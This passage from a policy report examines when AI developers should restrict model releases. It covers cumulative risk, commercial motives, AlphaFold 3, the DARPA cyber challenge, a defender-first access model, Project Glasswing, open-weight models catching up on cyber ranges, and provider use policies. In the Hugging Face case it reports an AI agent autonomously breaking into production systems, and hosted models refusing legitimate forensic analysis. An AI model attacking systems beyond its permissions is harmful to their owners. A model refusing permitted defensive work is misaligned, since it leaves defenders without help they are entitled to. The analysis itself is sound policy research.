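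Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss danger that builds up over a series of releases. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested them on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. One more such model therefore added little marginal risk. OpenAI reached the same judgment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), but it cautioned that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level.

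The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about compounding risks. Suppose ten releases each make a dangerous task 10% easier than the one before. Each looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they make the task about 2.6 times as easy. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a chosen year.

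Few developers measure any of this well, so for most systems premise 3 is an informed guess. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, and it advises developers to retest whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond the risk from closed models.

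### What commercial sale adds

The other four premises are not about money, so if they hold for a system, a charity planning to give it away would have as much reason to restrict it as a company planning to sell it.

The image generators behind much of the sexual abuse described above show that a system can be dangerous without being for sale. Many are free to download, and some run on an ordinary phone or laptop. By contrast, a company might sell a spam filter to thousands of businesses, yet someone who obtained a copy could do little with it except test junk mail until some got through. That would be a nuisance, but the seller could retrain the filter, and nobody would need a safety policy to decide whether to publish it. Sale is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify restriction. It could still strengthen the case, and premise 4 gives four reasons why it might.

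A business has an incentive to attract customers and make its system easy to use, which brings in people who could never have set up a research model. If the proportion of misusers stays the same, their number grows with the customer base. This is a good reason to monitor customers and limit what they can do, but a poor reason to withhold the weights, because publication would make the system available to at least as many people with no monitoring. Wide sale can even weaken the case for withholding. Once nearly everyone can buy access, publication adds few new users, and the only remaining benefit of hosting is whatever protection the safeguards provide.

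**Unknown users.** How much a developer knows about its users depends much more on how it gives them access than on whether it charges them. A researcher who shares a model with colleagues has some idea of what they want it for, while a company selling to the public usually does not. But a hosted service, paid or free, can collect far more information than an anonymous download, including account details and a record of requests. A free download can also require users to identify themselves. Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model for biologists, only to applicants who supply a name, a country and an institution.

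**Revenue.** Monitoring costs money for as long as the service runs, whereas a download costs its developer little once it is online. Shevlane concedes that hosting may be too great a burden for many university laboratories, and suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide on access. A company can pay for monitoring with income from customers, which makes restriction more practical and leaves the company little excuse for neglecting it, although the income does not make the system any more dangerous.

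Revenue also gives the company a reason to be lax, since blocking customers loses income and longer testing delays sales. OpenAI's 2022 account describes commercial incentives that supported safety and others that worked against it. The fine-tuning that taught its models to follow instructions began as safety research, and customers strongly preferred the resulting models. Limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. But OpenAI expected more powerful systems to need longer evaluation, at the expense of immediate profit. It also acknowledged that customers may want things that are bad for everyone else, such as fully automated copywriting.

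A seller is easier to sue than a loose group of volunteers because it has contracts, assets and an address. *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that open-source development can spread responsibility across many contributors. Kapoor and colleagues find that people usually expect closed models to meet product-safety standards, but have not settled how the developer and user of an open model should divide responsibility.

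Liability gives sellers a reason to be careful, but they may be careful about the wrong things. A company that fears lawsuits might block harmless requests that tend to attract them and neglect harms spread so thinly that nobody sues. The difference in liability between sellers and others also depends on the law, which can change. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source systems should face the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. If legislators agreed, this part of premise 4 would largely no longer hold.

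Premise 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Selling a system is a reason to expect more of its developer, which has more users to monitor, the money to monitor them and less excuse for not doing so. Whether the developer should withhold the system still depends on how dangerous it is, what alternatives are available and how well hosting it would work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and AlphaFold 3

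Two releases show how much money can affect whether a system is published, regardless of how dangerous it is. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to obtain systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. To accept prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their complete systems under an approved open-source licence, so that defenders and software developers could use the technology sooner (DARPA, 2024).

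DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Four teams published their systems the day DARPA announced the results, and DARPA promised the other three within weeks.

Attackers could use such systems too, so the marginal-risk test applies. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it had missed. Publication therefore gave both attackers and defenders more than existing free tools did. Some safeguards remained because DARPA had in effect opened the harnesses but not the models. The systems used commercial language models, for which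 each team received $50,000 of credit, and the companies hosting those models could still monitor requests and block customers. That protection will weaken as downloadable models improve, since a harness can often run on other models.

DARPA also designed the contest to favour defenders. A repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, which rewarded teams for a skill that attackers don't need. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 further flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, in a follow-up prize scheme. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, and Theori, which had come third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. This delay matters because the benefit of publishing a tool that both sides can use depends on which side adopts it faster, and attackers can adopt it without going through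 procurement.

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its drug-design spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. According to *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), the original paper, which *Nature* published on 8 May 2024, came with pseudocode (an outline of the program that a computer cannot run) and a free server for non-commercial use. It did not include working code. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that one of the paper's reviewers had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. That reviewer and other scientists complained in a letter that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented such predictions as a central achievement. More than 1,000 scientists signed the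 letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

Accounts differed on why access to AlphaFold 3 was restricted. *Nature*'s editor in chief told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors, including biosecurity, when making decisions about code. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the American biochemists' society ASBMB, noted that DeepMind had never explicitly cited biosecurity. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* mentions consulting more than 50 experts about its models' capabilities and risks, so safety was at least under discussion. But the company initially said that the server balanced research access with protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

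In November 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for *AlphaFold 3* and began giving the weights to academics on request. The request form's terms prohibit commercial use of the weights or predictions and let Google grant or refuse access at its "sole discretion". The code repository's licence now permits commercial use, but the weights remain restricted. Isomorphic Labs disclosed much less about its next system, a drug design engine. Its 2026 announcement offered "a glimpse at a subset" of the engine's capabilities (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), and Scientific American reported that the accompanying technical paper gave little insight into how to achieve similar results.

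Funding explains better than danger why the bug-finding systems are open and AlphaFold 3 is restricted. Danger alone would probably not have led to that result. DARPA set aside $29.5 million in prizes and wanted as many people as possible to use the results, whereas Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 in its own drug-design business. A public funder can therefore pay for openness that a company might not otherwise choose. The teams could still sell products, and Theori now sells a bug-finding system to businesses.

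### What restriction costs

Premise 5 compares losses and harms that nobody measures in the same units. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test assesses only marginal risk and cannot weigh it against the benefits of openness or the losses from not releasing a model.

The clearest losses are to science. Researchers need the weights for many studies of how a model works inside, and some experiments are impossible with a provider's filters switched on, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other. With AlphaFold 3, outside scientists waited six months for code, and by the protest letter's estimate, writing their own from the pseudocode would also take months. Structured access could partly offset these losses. Shevlane suggests that researchers send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the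 results. Developers could also give approved researchers special logins, or let them study copies of the model from earlier in its training. All of these depend on the developer's consent, so they are less useful for scrutinising the developer itself.

Published weights can also help competition by sparing smaller firms the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Atkinson argues that open releases have not ended the dominance of the leading companies, and that there is little evidence they benefit society more than proprietary systems do. If Atkinson is right, society loses less from restriction than its critics say. But there is also little evidence on how much harm restriction prevents, so Atkinson's argument weakens the case for publication without showing that restriction is better.

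Another objection is that the owner of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable use for everyone. Shevlane replies that publication lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. The weak also do not necessarily gain most from a technology that everyone can have. An employee, for example, cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane would instead have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. These arguments are a good answer to the idea that publishing a model automatically spreads power, but they do little to justify a company's control before any such body exists.

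Premise 5 is most convincing when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the developer gives outside researchers real access. It was weak for AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, when scientists could describe exactly what they had lost and nobody had publicly specified the harm that withholding the code would prevent.

### Safety reasons and business reasons

Safety reasons and business reasons are especially hard to separate in bans on training competing models. The AlphaFold 3 terms forbid using its predictions to train similar models. AlphaGenome is a Google DeepMind model that interprets DNA, and its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid training other machine-learning models except where the terms expressly permit it. ICLE describes a clause in Meta's Llama 3 licence that prohibits using the model to improve competing language models.

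Such bans can have a safety purpose. Someone who trains a new model on another model's answers may copy its abilities without its safeguards, and Shevlane counts this among the things structured access should prevent. A ban written for that purpose would apply to dangerous copies, whoever made them, and would let a rival build something harmless. Meta's clause instead prohibited helping competitors even when the result was harmless, though Meta had already given up control of dangerous modifications by letting anyone who accepted the licence download and alter Llama 3.

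Some companies openly say that they limit what they publish for business reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist did so about GPT-4, and *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) collected similar statements from smaller firms. ServiceNow, which makes business software, is less likely to publish work that it is building into products, because it wants "to maintain our ability to operate as an AI vendor". The chief executive of You.com said that a start-up should publish papers only once it is profitable. Cohere withholds some training data and performance improvements for both business and safety reasons, but has not publicly explained which reason applies to what.

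To help separate the motives, we can ask whether the developer would keep the limit if it brought no commercial advantage. The table gives answers for several limits. These answers are judgements based on the public record.

| Limit | Would it survive without a commercial advantage? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops people who misuse GPT-3 | Probably. Blocking users costs it income, at least in the short term |
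| Google puts a unique identifier in each copy of AlphaFold 3's weights | Unclear. It could help to trace a leak, whether the worry is misuse or lost sales |
| Google bars companies from using AlphaFold 3's weights | Probably not. A drug company is not obviously more dangerous than a university |
| Meta bars the use of Llama 3 to improve competing models | No. The clause protects Meta's market position and leaves other modifications open |
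| ServiceNow publishes less about what it is building into products | No, by its own account |
| Cohere withholds data and performance improvements | Unknown. It gives both reasons |

Outsiders cannot observe what a company would do in different circumstances, so they have to look for signs that its limits are sincere. A developer is probably sincere if it keeps a limit after the limit starts to cost it money, applies the limit to its own affiliates, or, as Shevlane proposes, lets a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. It is a bad sign if the developer cannot say what evidence would lead it to lift the limit.

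A fair way to ask which limits a developer would still want without any commercial advantage is to imagine that a grant has replaced the lost income, much as DARPA's prizes paid for systems that the teams then had to give away. Otherwise, many companies could not afford to host a model or monitor its users, and they might drop a limit for lack of money even though the danger was real.

A business motive does not make a limit wrong. Meta's or Google's terms might prevent some harm by accident, and a block that OpenAI imposes for fear of bad publicity restricts a customer as much as one imposed for safety. The motive matters more later, because a company that restricts a system for profit can be expected to loosen the limits when they stop being profitable, whether or not the danger has passed.

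## Whom a restriction delays

Keeping a system on its developer's servers rarely keeps its abilities from others permanently. Rivals build something similar, somebody may steal the weights, and sooner or later another developer publishes a comparable model. A restriction therefore only delays access, and the value of the delay depends on who has to wait. It helps if defenders can use the restricted system to repair their software while attackers have nothing like it, but does harm if attackers find a substitute first.

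### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that an attacker gains from published research only if they can apply it and would not have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs between components. A new insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and weights help anyone who could not pay for the training.

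Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new, enough people then work on a remedy, and the remedy is effective and cheap to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks usually do not meet the conditions. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

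Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, which are harder to change than locks. Criminals have used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security.

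The case for publishing AI systems that find software flaws is mixed. Programmers can patch the flaws, which favours openness. Publishing a single flaw tells the vendor what to fix, but publishing a system that finds thousands lets attackers discover flaws no vendor has heard of. The defenders' usual advantage also depends on having enough people to write the patches.

### Four policies and three groups

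Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the question into a mathematical model. A developer has finished an AI model with both helpful and harmful uses, and can choose between four policies:

- Controlled access. The developer hosts the model or limits it to approved users, and never publishes the weights.
- A defender-first window. Selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights after a set time.
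- Safeguarded open weights. The developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights. The developer publishes the weights immediately with hardly any safeguards.

The choice between restricted use and full publication affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get around a restriction by stealing the weights, training a copy on the hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect organisations, often with little money.

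Commey assumes that under a restriction each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, written λ (lambda). "Adequate" means good enough for the particular ability in question, such as finding software flaws. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the share of the group still waiting after t years is

e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. In the paper's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders still lack a substitute. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

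### Why a restriction can favour attackers

To compare the groups over the whole future, the model counts early access for more than late access, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year. A group that waits T years gets e^(−ρT) of the value it would have had from immediate access. Averaged over all the possible waits, this comes to

λ / (λ + ρ)

Sophisticated attackers therefore keep 73% (0.95/1.30) of the value of access despite the restriction, while defenders keep 67% (0.70/1.05). Because this fraction always rises with λ, whichever group finds substitutes faster keeps the larger fraction.

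The rates also determine how much publication would add. After one year, publication would help only those who would otherwise still be waiting for the ability, or 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders. If the ability is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more.

Publication is not always the right choice when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, partly because it also helps opportunistic attackers. They find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still lack one after a year, and publication would give them almost the full benefit. The ability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so publication adds 0.68 units of ability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders.

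The paper's own baseline is another counterexample, because immediate publication is not the best policy there even though sophisticated attackers are faster. Commey scores each policy by its discounted benefits minus its harms and a further deduction for irreversible losses, such as those from weights that stay in circulation. The units are arbitrary, and only the differences between scores matter. Commey then repeated the comparison with 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

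| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. Although the model assumes that sophisticated attackers remove safeguards, safeguarded weights did better than minimally restricted ones in most cases because the safeguards still deterred casual misusers.

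An attacker such as a state agency may already have an equivalent system. A restriction then does not delay that attacker, but it can still keep defenders from using the developer's system. The developer would have to justify the restriction entirely by its effect on other attackers and by the irreversible losses it avoids.

### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window gives protection only if the selected defenders finish deploying their defences before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which defenders deploy, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes and τ (tau) the length of the window in years.

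The chance that a defender deploys in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt, the chance of a successful deployment at that moment, and adding up all the moments from 0 to τ gives

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

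Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of 2 a year, taking six months on average, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. With a half-year window, the probability that defenders finish before both the attackers and the end of the window is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. Attackers finish first in another 25% of cases, and in the remaining 23% the window closes before either side has finished.

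| Defenders' rate (per year) | Attackers' rate (per year) | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 year | 64% |
| 2 | 0.95 | No limit | 68% |
| 2.5 (the paper's baseline) | 0.95 | 6 months | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Doubling the window from six months to a year adds 12 points, and removing the limit adds only 4 more. When attackers are fast and defenders slow, as in the last row, even an unlimited window would work just one time in nine. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, as well as a date.

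### Assumptions behind the results

The inputs are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32.3% when Commey widened it. These percentages reflect Commey's choice of inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Assumptions about the general benefits of access and the risks of controlled systems, such as a break-in at the provider, affected the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed did. The formulas are more useful for identifying what a developer needs to measure than for choosing a policy.

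The constant rate is doubtful too. It implies that attackers who have waited eleven months are no closer to a substitute than on the first day. But AI models improve fairly steadily, so a substitute is unlikely to appear in the first week and more likely to appear later. If attackers were certain to find nothing for six months, the half-year window in the example would succeed 63% of the time instead of 52%.

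Commey also treats each group's search as independent of the others'. This assumption suits theft, but when a rival model is published, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. The gap between their waits therefore shrinks as more substitutes come from open-weight releases, and the outcome then depends on how quickly each group can use the download. An extension of Commey's model covers this case by giving both groups the weights at the same time. At the baseline settings, immediate safeguarded publication beat the defender-first window only if defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers.

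Commey includes rivals' releases in the attackers' rate. Shevlane and Dafoe would object, because they argue that a developer should not excuse publication on the ground that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. Commey is right for predicting what one company's restriction will achieve, because attackers can use a rival's model whether or not its release was wise. As a norm for everyone, though, the approach can be self-fulfilling, because if each developer publishes in the expectation that others will, substitutes will arrive quickly.

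### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic put a defender-first policy into practice by launching Project Glasswing. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations build or maintain software that much of the internet and other infrastructure depends on. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

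The project differs from Commey's window because Anthropic did not plan to publish the weights at the end. It intended to make similar models generally available once it had better safeguards. The head start could end sooner if another company released an equally capable model without those safeguards.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

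Outsiders cannot check most of the total flaw count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that no public count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for withholding details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But this means the best evidence on whether defenders used their head start is private.

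By May, the slow part of software security had also shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. Anthropic reported that some open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

### How many flaws maintainers patched

The public figures cover a separate effort in which Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the numbers of vulnerabilities reported and patched in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the numbers for November.

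| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws have never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms check them first, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. That percentage slightly overstates the system's performance because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The count of patches is probably too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but each patch protects only the people who install it.

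VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. The company, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 of them new since early September. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others low in severity. The total number of fixes is almost certainly higher than 217, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches and VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic. KIberblick compared the two sets of figures and found that only part of the criticism held up. The complaint about overloaded maintainers is stronger, and Anthropic largely agrees with it.

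VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number may be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because the head start worked and defenders fixed the flaws that mattered before attackers knew of them.

The patch counts allow a rough check on Commey's deployment rate. If we generously assume that all 629 patches repaired flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers fixed 39% of those 1,596 flaws by 2 November, about five and a half months later. At a constant rate, that is 1.1 a year, less than half of Commey's baseline of 2.5. With the attackers' rate left at 0.95, a half-year head start would succeed for about 34% of flaws. The true deployment rate for open-source software was even lower, unless Anthropic missed many quiet fixes.

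Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used one of its publicly available models, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also had paid staff and did not have to report flaws to volunteers. Wider access to Mythos Preview would have done little for a volunteer who already had more reports than they could handle. It could have helped if the volunteer had used the model to write patches, as many Glasswing partners did.

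### Which defenders had to wait

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after consulting the US government among others. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group. Organisations in those sectors that joined in June had waited about eight weeks. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had selected roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those it expected to need the tools.

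Counting organisations understates the coverage, because many partners were vendors whose software other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital outside the project benefits when its supplier fixes a flaw, if it installs the update. It gets no such help with software written by its own staff or by a small supplier that also lacks access. Defenders outside the project could still use the weaker models that Anthropic offered to the public, and Anthropic gave some security teams the tools it had developed with its partners.

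Defenders with ordinary hosted access can face delays as well. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines.

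Commey, who describes the case, warns against reading too much into it. Nobody measured how often the commercial models refused or how long an exemption would have taken. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted model ready to run locally when hosted ones refuse.

### How soon other models caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The first close rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already appeared. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an AISI range from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI dates the jump in both models' abilities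 to April 2026.

The head start ends completely only when open-weight models catch up, because the provider of a rival hosted model still controls who uses it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the shorter lag did not predict when open-weight models would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

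Less than four months after Glasswing began, an open-weight model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model on this attack, which takes 32 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

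Moonshot AI's next model closed most of the remaining gap. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. The lag was about five months, within the earlier estimate. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that on one range the Chinese model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

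The comparison was with Mythos 5, so it does not show exactly when open-weight models matched Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted no more than about eight months. The ranges had no human defenders, and AISI warned that success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected network.

Not everybody can use a model as soon as it becomes available. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors working together. A state agency can afford that, while a small hospital or a lone criminal would have to rent access from somebody who can. Commey therefore separates the lag between releases, the time a group needs to obtain a usable substitute, and the time it needs to act on it. Good measurements exist only for the lag between releases.

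Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into AISI's hardest range, but two newer OpenAI models already had. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. If open-source maintainers patch no faster than they did between May and November 2026, most of the flaws that the newest closed models find in their software will still be unpatched then.

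## Which limits on use are appropriate

While a restriction lasts, the provider has to decide who may use the system and for what. Limits that are too loose also give attackers the early access meant for defenders, while overly tight ones keep the system from hospitals, scientists and small firms without making anyone safer.

### Four kinds of limit

Providers restrict use in four ways:

- By user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids access that breaks its separate rules on supported regions, and people whom the company has banned may not return through another account. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) set a minimum age of 18 for a single function, an agent that carries out tasks for the user.
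- By purpose. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty and gambling for real money, among much else.
- By function. Anthropic has real-time safeguards that block some answers, whatever the user wants them for.
- By condition. The customer gets the function but has to accept identity checks, logging or human review. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days so that it can look for violations.

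Whether a use is harmful depends mostly on its purpose, but the provider sees only a request, an account and perhaps a payment card. Providers therefore use the other kinds of limit as substitutes for limits on purpose. For example, they block a function for everybody, then restore it to people who have verified their identity. These substitutes always restrict some innocent users, and much of the disagreement about limits is over how many.

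### What three developers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid child sexual abuse material, terrorism and fraud, but they differ on much else. The table compares their general policies as of late 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

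| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Forbids | Forbids | Does not name weapons, but forbids facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal activity |
| Looking for flaws in another party's computer system | Allows with the owner's permission | Forbids malicious or abusive activity; does not mention authorised tests | Forbids malware and disruption; does not mention authorised tests |
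| Political campaigning | Forbids only deceptive or disruptive methods | Forbids | Forbids only deception |
| Sexually explicit content about adults | Forbids | Forbids sexual violence and non-consensual content | Forbids |
| Decisions about jobs, loans or insurance | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was involved | Requires human review | Requires human supervision if the decision could damage someone's rights |
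| Police decisions about suspects | Forbids | Requires OpenAI's approval | Has no specific rule |

A provider may forbid a use that its policy doesn't mention. All three companies ban illegal uses in general terms, and some limits are in other documents. For instance, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* from March 2023 barred customers from using the services to develop machine-learning models, a restriction that its prohibited-use policy doesn't mention.

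Anthropic lists specific uses at length. Google's policy is about a page long, and the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's customers therefore have to guess more than Anthropic's about which uses are allowed.

Developers' use policies have differed for years. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct banned uses across 30 developers. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. A cloud company that resells several developers' models has to enforce several sets of rules, and a person who uses a few assistants in a day can break one developer's rules by doing what another allows.

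### Seven criteria

No outside standard settles which of these rules are good ones. The following criteria are a reasonable start:

1. The limit answers to a specific harm. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it works or when to drop it. Klyman noticed that more developers explicitly banned misinformation (26 of 30) than child abuse material (21), and suspected that some worried more about politics and reputation than about harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since all 30 also banned illegal content.
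2. It is no wider than needed. Meta's Llama 2 policy prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury, without defining the term. Klyman points out that this could cover a company using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Anthropic is more careful with insurance, where a person must review decisions on claims, except a decision simply to pay.
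3. People can understand it. Honest users are the ones who read the rules, so a vague rule mostly deters them. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without explaining whether that means tests of its own models, of other people's systems or of both.
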